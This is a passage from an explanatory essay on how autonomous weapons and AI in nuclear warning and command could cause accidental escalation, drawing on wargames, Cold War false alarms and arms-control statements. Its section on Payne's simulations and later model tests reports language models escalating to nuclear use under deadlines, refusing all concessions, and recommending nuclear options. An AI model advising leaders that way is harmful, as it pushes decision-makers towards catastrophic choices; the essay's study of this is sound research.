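The result is reassuring for a country that wants to shoot down a stray drone, because the owner will probably not retaliate. It is little help in predicting the response to a stray drone that kills people where it lands, because those deaths are as serious as deaths caused by a bomber. Governments are also tempted to fly more drones because they are cheap and expendable. If drones halved the risk of escalation per incident but flew three times as many missions, with the same rate of incidents per mission, the total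 risk would rise by half.

Another experiment did centre on an accident with an AI weapon. In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 national security experts in 48 teams advised an American president during a simulated standoff near Taiwan. The teams first set rules for using a new AI weapon. Some read that it was accurate and others that it wasn't, and some read that its crew was well trained. The president then used the weapon regardless of their advice, and it misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia. Some teams then faced a China that wanted to escalate, and others one that wanted to keep the status quo.

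China's posture changed what the teams did after the misfire. The weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no significant effect on the rules the teams set beforehand. This fits the argument that the setting matters more than the hardware, though a game with 48 teams can detect only large effects. With 24 teams on each side of a comparison, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 28 percentage points in the share of teams choosing a given action. Every team faced a misfire by an AI weapon, so the game can't show whether teams would have reacted differently to a sailor firing by mistake.

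In 2025, the Stanford researcher Jacquelyn Schneider's wargaming group ran a later version with the roles reversed. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating (2026) describes playing a Chinese general whose fleet had an AI defence system that was 95% accurate in tests. His group insisted that a person approve each shot. In the script, the system malfunctioned anyway and killed Americans, and the United States moved towards a formal alliance with Taiwan. All the groups kept a person in control throughout, even as the crisis worsened.

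In CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security played through a crisis between two fictional nuclear powers. One group received an estimate of the rival's AI capabilities and the other did not. Their first responses did not differ significantly, and more than 60% of players in each group combined several tools, such as diplomacy and sanctions. The players without the estimate worried more about what the rival's software might misread. The similar responses are evidence against the idea that the mere existence of AI makes people reckless, but the evidence is weak because each group had only about 15 players, and the first round contained no accident.

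Surveys of the public measure whether people want such weapons at all. *Algorithmic Aversion?* reports that in an experiment with a large sample of Americans, attitudes depended significantly on how error-prone respondents thought autonomous weapons were compared with human-operated ones. A government could therefore lose support at home after an accident. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* (2026) warns that most such experiments have used American respondents and often "terrorist" targets, which may inflate approval. Attacking terrorists is also a very different scenario from an error against a nuclear rival.

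### Accidents rarely start wars, but people had time to think

None of the accidents described here led to a new war between the states involved. Iran and the United States did not go to war over flight 655, and Pakistan did not fire back in 2022. This record is encouraging, but it covers few cases. If five independent accidents each had a 45% chance of starting a war, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of them did (0.55⁵). Counting the many smaller, forgotten incidents would bring the estimated chance of war per accident well below 45%, so it is fair to say that such accidents have rarely started wars.

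In these cases the people deciding on retaliation had hours or days, even when the crew that fired had seconds. In the clearest example, from the Cuban Missile Crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane on 27 October 1962 without Moscow's authorisation. American officials had already agreed in principle to bomb the missile site responsible if this happened, and a machine following that rule would have done so. President Kennedy held back, and said only that the United States should attack the sites if more planes came under fire.

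*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that if several states have automatic retaliation, a false alarm could grow into full-scale war before anyone intervenes. Suppose each side answers an attack with one and a half times the force it received. After ten replies, the force is about 58 times as large (1.5¹⁰). If cabinets meet for six hours before each reply, this takes two and a half days, which probably gives someone time to ask what started the fighting. If software replies within 30 seconds, it takes at most five minutes.

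Keating recalls a mild precedent from financial markets, the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and the Dow Jones index lost almost 9% within minutes. The index recovered in under an hour, but a city would take far longer to recover from bombing.

The military evidence is scarcer. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) found that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in its wargame. It also judged that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. RAND calls the study exploratory, and one wargame can show that escalation is possible but not how likely it is. The Forge, an Australian defence publication, similarly criticises a Center for Naval Analyses report for calling automated systems escalatory with few real cases to support it.

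The best objection is that no sensible government would build such a machine. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that many of the alarming scenarios assume leaders would give up control over escalation, which is what they most want to keep. It accepts, however, that fast conventional fighting could push leaders into snap judgements, even if a person still makes each one. A president who has three minutes to act on a high-confidence recommendation from the system controls the decision only formally.

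Separating interception from retaliation resolves much of this disagreement. A battery that automatically shoots down an incoming drone may hit the wrong aircraft, as the Patriots did, but it doesn't commit its government to an attack, as software that automatically fires at the launch site would. The historical record supports keeping people in charge of retaliation, because that is where the pause helped. It doesn't show that systems without the pause would be safe, since none of these accidents involved such a system.

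### Would anyone believe that the machine did it?

A government whose drone has killed foreigners by mistake will want to say that nobody ordered the attack. A government that had ordered it would say the same, because the claim is easy to make. The denial is therefore weak evidence, and listeners rely on what they already thought of the government.

After shooting down flight 655, the United States apologised and said it would offer compensation, while Iran accused it of acting deliberately, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The American report probably didn't help, since Crowe's endorsement held Iran principally responsible. In 2023 China said that a balloon over the United States was a civilian craft blown off course, but Washington called it a spy balloon and shot it down. If American forces had boarded the Chinese ship in 2026 and Washington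 had truthfully blamed a chatbot, Beijing might well have dismissed the explanation.

People seem ready to believe that machines make dangerous mistakes. In a survey experiment in *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), Russian nuclear threats that relied on automation raised the perceived risk of mistaken use by more than 13 percentage points. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reviews research in which people blamed highly autonomous machines more than supervised ones, though most studies found that they blamed machines less than humans. This lower blame could soften public anger a little, but much of the research concerns civilian harm, such as self-driving car crashes, that nobody suspects a foreign government of planning.

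Autonomy can even make an honest explanation of an error less convincing. In RAND's wargame, players changed their systems' level of autonomy to signal resolve. A state that has threatened its rival this way can hardly disown what its systems do next, because the risk of losing control was part of the threat.

The owner can show that it did not intend an attack more convincingly through actions that would disadvantage an attacker than through words. It can ground the rest of its drones, hand over the flight log or let the other side inspect the wreckage. However, these steps may reveal military secrets, and a learned model's log may show what it did without showing why. India did not share its investigation of the BrahMos launch, so Pakistan had to rely on India's account.

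### What a phone call can do

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban crisis. A hotline lets a country quickly warn another of an accidental attack, but only if it knows the accident has happened. Suppose it takes three minutes to notice that the drone from the start of this section is lost, and four more to reach the right officer across the border. The call would come three minutes before impact. If the weapon were a missile as fast as the BrahMos, the call would come after impact, but it could still prevent retaliation unless the retaliation was automated.

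For a hotline to help, one side also has to call and the other has to answer. India and Pakistan had a military hotline in 2022, but Pakistan complained that India had not immediately told it about the launch. After the Americans shot down the balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Written agreements can settle in advance what each side should do, but they cover only the weapons they name. India and Pakistan have promised since 2005 to warn each other of ballistic missile tests, but that promise doesn't cover the BrahMos, which is a cruise missile. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 agreement on how the American and Soviet navies should behave near each other at sea. It would give states a forum for sharing information about deployed systems that use machine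 learning. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, explain that such confidence-building measures work through openness and cooperation and don't limit how many weapons anyone has. They are easier to sign because a state doesn't have to give up any of its drones.

Breaking Defense reported in 2024 on a wargame by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, and Stanford's Hoover Institution. The experts involved concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for uncrewed aircraft and vessels even if China refused them or broke them. A drone that keeps its distance from a Chinese ship is less likely to hit it, whether or not China has agreed to the rules.

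## Nuclear warning and command

Governments had hours or days to decide whether to retaliate after an airliner was shot down or a missile went astray, but a government that detects incoming nuclear missiles may have only minutes. It depends on its nuclear command and control, meaning the sensors, communications and procedures it uses to detect a nuclear attack and to order or withhold a response.

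### From launch to decision

A long-range missile burns its engines for about three to five minutes after launch. Satellites with infrared sensors can detect the hot exhaust within about a minute and estimate where the missile came from. Once the engines stop, ground radars are used to track the missile. The Earth's curvature blocks their beams, so they detect a missile from another continent only after it has climbed above their horizon, perhaps ten minutes into a half-hour flight.

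In the United States, officers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command, compare these reports and judge how likely it is that the attack is real. If they can't rule it out, they set up a conference call with senior commanders and finally the president, who alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons. The time left for that decision is

time to decide = flight time − detection and assessment − briefing − sending the order and launching

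If detection and assessment take five minutes, the briefing takes five, and sending the order and launching take eight, a 30-minute missile flight leaves the president 12 minutes to decide. A missile from a submarine near the coast might arrive in 15 minutes, three minutes before those steps could be completed. Ronald Reagan wrote after his presidency that he would have had six minutes to decide.

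This deadline applies only if the leader wants to launch land-based missiles before the incoming ones destroy them. Submarines at sea would probably survive, so a leader who relied on them could wait for proof of an attack and still retaliate. But ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with the former American officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, raises the possibility that future AI could make submarines at sea detectable. Leaders who feared this would have more reason to launch on a warning alone.

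### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, failures by both people and ordinary automation let data from a training exercise into NORAD's live warning computer. Screens there, at the bomber and missile headquarters in Nebraska, and at the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet attack. It looked convincing because the exercise was designed to be realistic. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not aboard. Officers then contacted the crews at the satellite stations and radars, who had detected no missiles, and the alarm ended within minutes.

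On 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed two submarine-launched missiles, and seconds later many more. The screens cleared, then showed land-based missiles, while the Pentagon's screens showed something different. Bomber crews started their engines. A faulty chip worth 46 cents had caused the alarm. NORAD's equipment constantly sent messages reporting zero missiles to confirm that the line was working, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Officers became suspicious because the numbers changed without any pattern, the displays at different headquarters didn't match, and no sensor had detected a launch. The chip caused another alarm three days later.

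This was a hardware fault, but better message software would have caught it. If each message had ended with the sum of its digits, "000" would have been sent with a 0. When the chip changed it to "200", the sum would no longer have matched, and the receiving computer could have rejected the message.

The Soviet alarm came on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. A new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more, with its highest level of confidence. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a country starting a nuclear war would fire far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and the staff who watched the satellite images could see no exhaust. Radars later found nothing either. Investigators concluded that the satellite had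 misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile exhaust, so this was a failure of ordinary automation.

Petrov couldn't launch anything himself, and his superiors could have waited for the radars, so it is uncertain how close the world came to war. He said later that he had been only about half sure the alarm was false. His main argument, that a real attack would involve more than a few missiles, was also less reliable than it sounds, because an attacker might fire a few first to destroy headquarters and communications.

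### Why almost every alarm is false

From 1977 to 1984, there were no real attacks, but American warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms, or almost three a week. Officers dismissed nearly all of them quickly.

Even if a warning system rarely gave false alarms, most of its alarms would be false because nuclear attacks are so rare. Suppose one false alarm a year reaches a country's leaders, the chance of a real attack in any year is one in 1,000, and the system never misses an attack. In 1,000 years the leaders would receive about 1,000 false alarms and one real one, so 99.9% of alarms would be false. If engineers made false alarms ten times rarer, 99% would still be false.

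A crisis changes the calculation. If the chance of an attack in a particular week rises to 1%, and the chance of a false alarm stays at one in 52, then

chance that an alarm is real = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.019) ≈ 34%

The leaders should now take the alarm much more seriously, although it is still probably false. Nobody knows the chance of an attack, so a leader's estimate will depend heavily on fear and recent intelligence. False alarms may also become more common in a crisis, when both sides move forces and test equipment.

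### Two sensors and one model

Warning systems combine satellites with radars because different things fool them. Sunlight on clouds can look like exhaust to an infrared camera but doesn't affect radar. In 1960 an American radar in Greenland mistook the rising Moon for a missile attack, which an infrared satellite would not have done. The value of a second sensor depends on this difference:

chance that both err = chance that the first errs × chance that the second errs when the first has

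Suppose each of two sensors gives a false report in one case out of 100. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in one case out of 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). But if the second sensor is also wrong in half of the cases in which the first is, both are wrong in one case out of 200 (0.01 × 0.5). That is 50 times as often, although neither sensor has become less accurate.

A single AI model that fuses satellite and radar data could link the two sensors' errors. For example, a satellite might mistake sunlight for a launch while the radar shows only faint noise. If almost every satellite report in the model's training data came with a missile on the radar, the model could treat the noise as a weak missile track. The screen would then show two sensors in agreement, although the radar had detected nothing. The model can also raise false alarms through its own errors. If it does so in one case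 out of 1,000, the whole system will raise false alarms at least that often, however good the sensors are.

The warning systems behind the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 had a similar weakness without any AI. The mistakes arose in equipment that handled data after it left the sensors, so having two kinds of sensor did not keep the false attack off the screens. Officers corrected the mistakes by checking with the separate sensor crews.

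Fusion does have advantages, though. If each sensor independently misses 5% of missiles and both must detect a missile for it to count, the system misses almost 10% (1 − 0.95²). A good model could miss fewer by accepting very strong evidence from one sensor. A sensible design would show the model's assessment alongside the two original displays, run each display on separate software, and let officers see when the three disagree.

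### Five places for AI

"AI in nuclear command" can mean anything from filtering out noise to ordering a launch.

| Place | What AI could do | What an error could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor processing | Tell missile exhaust from sunlight | A report of a missile that isn't there, or a missed launch |
| Threat assessment | Combine sensor data and intelligence to judge whether an attack is under way | A response to a harmless launch |
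| Planning | Match weapons to targets and prepare options for a leader | A leader who never sees the option to wait |
| Communications security | Detect intruders in command networks | A blocked order, or a forged message that gets through |
| Launch authority | Decide to launch | Nuclear war without a human decision |

Sensor processing and threat assessment are easy to confuse. In January 1995, Russian radar crews correctly detected a large rocket rising off Norway, but it was carrying instruments to study the northern lights, and Norway's advance notice had not reached the crews. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose nuclear briefcase was switched on. A perfect missile detector would have made the same report. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) similarly argues that AI may detect launches well but lack the political and military context to judge whether one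 is a threat.

American projects cover the first two of these places. According to Agahi, existing systems are semi-automated and people interpret the results. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss.

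Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) that the Pentagon is also introducing AI into the cybersecurity of nuclear command. They said nuclear uses are clearly a lower priority than conventional planning, intelligence and office work.

McGuire told ChinaTalk that a ban on all AI in nuclear command would be "profoundly wrong", because early warning stands to benefit greatly, and that only the decision to use the weapons must stay with the president. But the president's decision depends on what the other systems report. In the earlier example, the main reason to launch would come from a fusion model that turned noise into a missile track, even though the model had no launch authority.

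### What nuclear states have disclosed

In 2022 the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. Britain and France made similar commitments the same year, according to ChinaTalk. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) counts seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having promised human control in some form. Outsiders can learn little from these promises about what software the states use.

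China has traditionally kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles, which gave its leaders time. The Pentagon believes China is now building the satellites, radars and procedures to launch on warning. India, Pakistan and Israel disclose very little. A 2022 North Korean law calls for an "automatic" nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command system, but it is unclear whether a machine would launch the strike or officers would do so under standing orders.

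Russia has the best-known automated system, Perimeter, also called Dead Hand. Soviet engineers completed it in the 1980s so that the country could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. According to former Soviet officers, commanders switch it on during a crisis. It then monitors for the tremors, flashes and radiation of nuclear explosions, and checks whether the military leadership can still communicate. If it detects explosions and the leadership is silent, launch authority passes to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew can launch rockets that, in flight, broadcast firing orders to the remaining missiles.

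A Russian general confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service. Accounts of the system describe rule-based automation with people at the last step, and there is no public evidence that Russia has added machine learning. ChinaTalk discusses why Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States doesn't. One likely reason is that Moscow worries more about losing its leadership in a first strike.

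Perimeter may even make war by false alarm less likely, because a leader who trusts it to retaliate can wait for proof of an attack. But its checks may not be independent, since heavy conventional bombing could shake the ground and cut communications at the same time. The radiation sensors and the crew would still be safeguards against a mistaken launch, but a fully automatic version would have no crew.

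### Payne's simulated crises

Some researchers study how language models would advise leaders by having the models play those leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match the signal. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

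In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, which in this game meant a limited strike on a military target. The figure does not mean that the models chose nuclear weapons 95% of the time or that 95% of games ended in all-out nuclear war. In the remaining game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear use.

Players reached all-out nuclear war three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because of a rule that simulated accidents by replacing some nuclear-level actions with more extreme ones. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one of the accidental cases and several tactical strikes in the other. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* takes its title from this count and questions the rule's design. The criticism is fair, because the number of accidental wars depends partly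 on Payne's decision to set the chance of an accident at 5% to 15% for each nuclear-level action.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline, so a test without deadlines would have made it look much safer than it was. Its win rate against the other models rose from 0% without deadlines to 75% with them. On the last turn of one game, it reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat".

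However, the games with deadlines also had different stories from the games without them. In one, whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another, defeat would destroy the player's government. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story, but thinks the deadline is the more likely explanation because each model behaved consistently across scenarios. Playing the same story with and without a deadline would show which explanation is right.

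The scoring also favoured aggression. On each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game. Threats to destroy cities counted in full only after one side had used a tactical nuclear weapon. The models received descriptions of the actions without their numerical values, but they could track changes in territory. No model chose any of the eight concessions. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming", but it is less surprising in a game that gives territory to the more aggressive side.

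### Replies and tests of newer models

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) found much calmer behaviour in a game of their own. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute, chose their own goals, and wrote their moves freely instead of picking from a menu. The players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

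This suggests the instructions may matter more than the model. League and Dawson attribute a competing explanation to Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, which is that models learn from a literature full of threats and deterrence theory but with little about how crises end. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell which explanation is right. The two may work together, if a goal such as winning leads a model to the strategies most common in its training data.

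Scale AI, which tests AI models, and the think tank CSIS published a much larger test on 3 December 2026. They gave eight frontier models 151 scenarios written by experts and collected about 380,000 answers. On questions about how far to escalate, some models recommended an escalatory nuclear option about 23% of the time and others only 8%. The test consists of separate questions rather than a simulated crisis, so it doesn't replicate Payne's games with newer models.

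The lower percentages don't contradict Payne's result. If a model chose a nuclear option in 8% of decisions, independently each time, the chance that it would do so at least once in 20 decisions would be

1 − 0.92²⁰ ≈ 81%

Decisions in a real crisis are not independent, but the calculation shows why a rate that seems low for a single answer can be alarming over a whole crisis.

The models were also unstable. When Scale AI asked the same escalation question five times, the models gave the same answer every time for only 43% of questions on average. They chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Adding sentences that pushed towards a nuclear strike changed the rate by at most about eight percentage points. Payne's deadlines had a larger effect, though facing defeat on the last turn is a different kind of pressure from an added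 sentence.

The comparison with people is limited. Payne notes that Lamparth and colleagues ran a wargame with both security experts and language models, and found the models significantly more aggressive. But people in a game know that nobody will die, so their choices are also an imperfect guide to a real crisis. *Something Very Alarming Happens When You Give AI the Nuclear Codes* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Payne as doubting that anybody is realistically handing machines the keys to nuclear silos. A more realistic concern is that a leader under a deadline asks a model for options and receives a list that begins with a strike and contains no concessions.

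### Could AI prevent false alarms?

Agahi makes the optimistic case for AI in nuclear warning. Software could compare the heat pattern of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and flag readings that suggest a sensor is malfunctioning. Without it, analysts may struggle to process the growing volume of data quickly enough in a crisis.

The three Cold War alarms give a rough idea of what this could achieve. In 1980, software that looked for odd patterns would probably have flagged the jumping numbers, although a simple checksum would have been enough. In 1983, a model trained on examples of sunlight reflecting off clouds could have recognised it. But the system was new and the angle of the light unusual, so a model trained without such examples might have reported missiles as confidently as the real system did. In 1979, better recognition would not have helped, because the exercise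 data was designed to look exactly like an attack, and the remedy was to check where the data came from.

Training AI to recognise a nuclear attack is a lasting problem because developers have recordings of test launches but none of a real attack, so they must rely on simulations. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) calls the difference between peacetime and crisis data one of the main obstacles to using AI safely for nuclear decisions.

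Fewer false alarms could also make people trust the remaining ones too much. The number that leads to a response is

false alarms per year × chance that people act on one

If a warning system produced one false alarm a year and people had a 1% chance of acting on it, there would be one mistaken response per century on average. If AI reduced false alarms to one every ten years, but people became 20 times as likely to act on each one, there would be two per century. The AI would reduce mistaken responses only if the chance of people acting on a false alarm rose less than tenfold. These figures are invented, and no one has measured the real ones, but they show why a developer's claim of fewer false alarms isn't enough to establish that a system lowers the risk.

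In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, September 2026), Isabelle Williams points out that AI is already entering intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support, all of which can shape how leaders interpret a warning. She questions what human control means if leaders depend on AI assessments, or if AI speeds up events so much that leaders need it to keep up. Frontier model developers generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand the models.

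Williams wants every nuclear state to carry out regular, independent reviews of how its systems could lead to accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A state can review its own systems without having to trust a rival. Reviewers could also have found the causes of the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, which lay in ordinary connections between computers.

In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) focus on the human decision-maker, warning that current AI could amplify people's mental blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information. One blind spot is psychic numbing, the tendency to feel less for each victim as the number of victims grows. An AI adviser that presents ten million deaths as a line in a table could make this numbing worse.

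Agahi expects AI to condense information, while Slovic and Lin fear it will produce too much. Both could happen, because the same system can summarise satellite data for officers and give a president 40 options. Deliberate deception adds false information. According to the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg, Erin Dumbacher warns in Foreign Affairs that a deepfake (a convincing fake video, image or recording) could persuade a nuclear-armed leader that an enemy was about to strike first.

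None of these warnings is based on a known case in which AI caused a nuclear alarm. The closest case is the false report about the Chinese ship, which officials had time to investigate.

### What the US–China statement covers

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This covers launch authority but not sensor processing, threat assessment, planning or communications. A president of either country could therefore approve a launch because of an AI model's mistaken warning without violating the statement.

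The American promise of 2022 is wider than the 2024 statement because it includes actions critical to "informing" the president's decision. Vaddi, who worked on arms control in the White House, told ChinaTalk that the 2024 statement was much simpler, and he described it as a sign that both countries have the same intent rather than an agreement. It doesn't define human control or provide a way to check compliance. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't easily establish what software is running in a rival's bunker, and neither country would want to show it to them.

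The statement still has some value, because China rarely commits itself to anything on nuclear policy and there is no sign that President Trump has withdrawn the US commitment. Chatham House proposes extending it to all nuclear-armed states, or having each make its own declaration if a joint one is too difficult. Russia would be hard to bring in. Asia Research Institute's *A nuclear war started by AI sounds like sci-fiction. It isn’t* reports that until January 2025 Moscow refused to discuss reducing nuclear risks, including those from AI, unless the talks also covered Ukraine.

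*Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) reports that American and Chinese officials returned to talks on AI in May 2026. A useful next step would be a promise that no single AI model will stand between the sensors and the people who assess a warning. This would be as hard to verify as the first promise, but each country would have a selfish reason to keep it, because its own false alarms endanger it too.

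### How a conventional weapon could blind nuclear sensors

The statement also doesn't cover conventional weapons, which could damage a warning system by mistake. Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war* includes an incident with conventionally armed autonomous weapons as one possible pathway.

Many sensors serve both nuclear and conventional conflict. American missile-warning satellites helped warn troops in Iraq of Iran's conventional missiles in January 2020. An enemy may therefore have an ordinary military reason to attack sensors that also watch for nuclear missiles. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones struck a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir, and satellite images showed damage. That attack was deliberate, but a drone could also hit such a radar by accident if its navigation system gave a false position or its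 software mistook the radar for an air-defence one.

Malware meant to disable an air-defence network's computers could copy itself into the nuclear warning network and shut that down too, if the two networks shared a connection and used the same software. In 2017, Russian military hackers released the NotPetya malware in Ukraine, and it spread to companies around the world, which shows that an attacker can badly misjudge where malware will go.

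Losing the radar looks like the beginning of an attack, because anyone planning a nuclear first strike would want to blind the country first. The country also can no longer check satellite reports against the radar, so a false report would go unchallenged once in 100 cases, compared with once in 10,000 in the earlier example. If sunlight then causes a false satellite alarm, the duty officer will have more reason than Petrov did to believe it.

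Armed forces can reduce this danger without a treaty. Early-warning radars are huge and their positions are public, so planners could put them on no-strike lists and program drones to stay well away from them. The lists would not stop a drone that miscalculates its position, so planners could also route long-range drones far from these radars. Governments could also keep warning networks physically separate from conventional air-defence networks, so that an attack on one does not disable the other.
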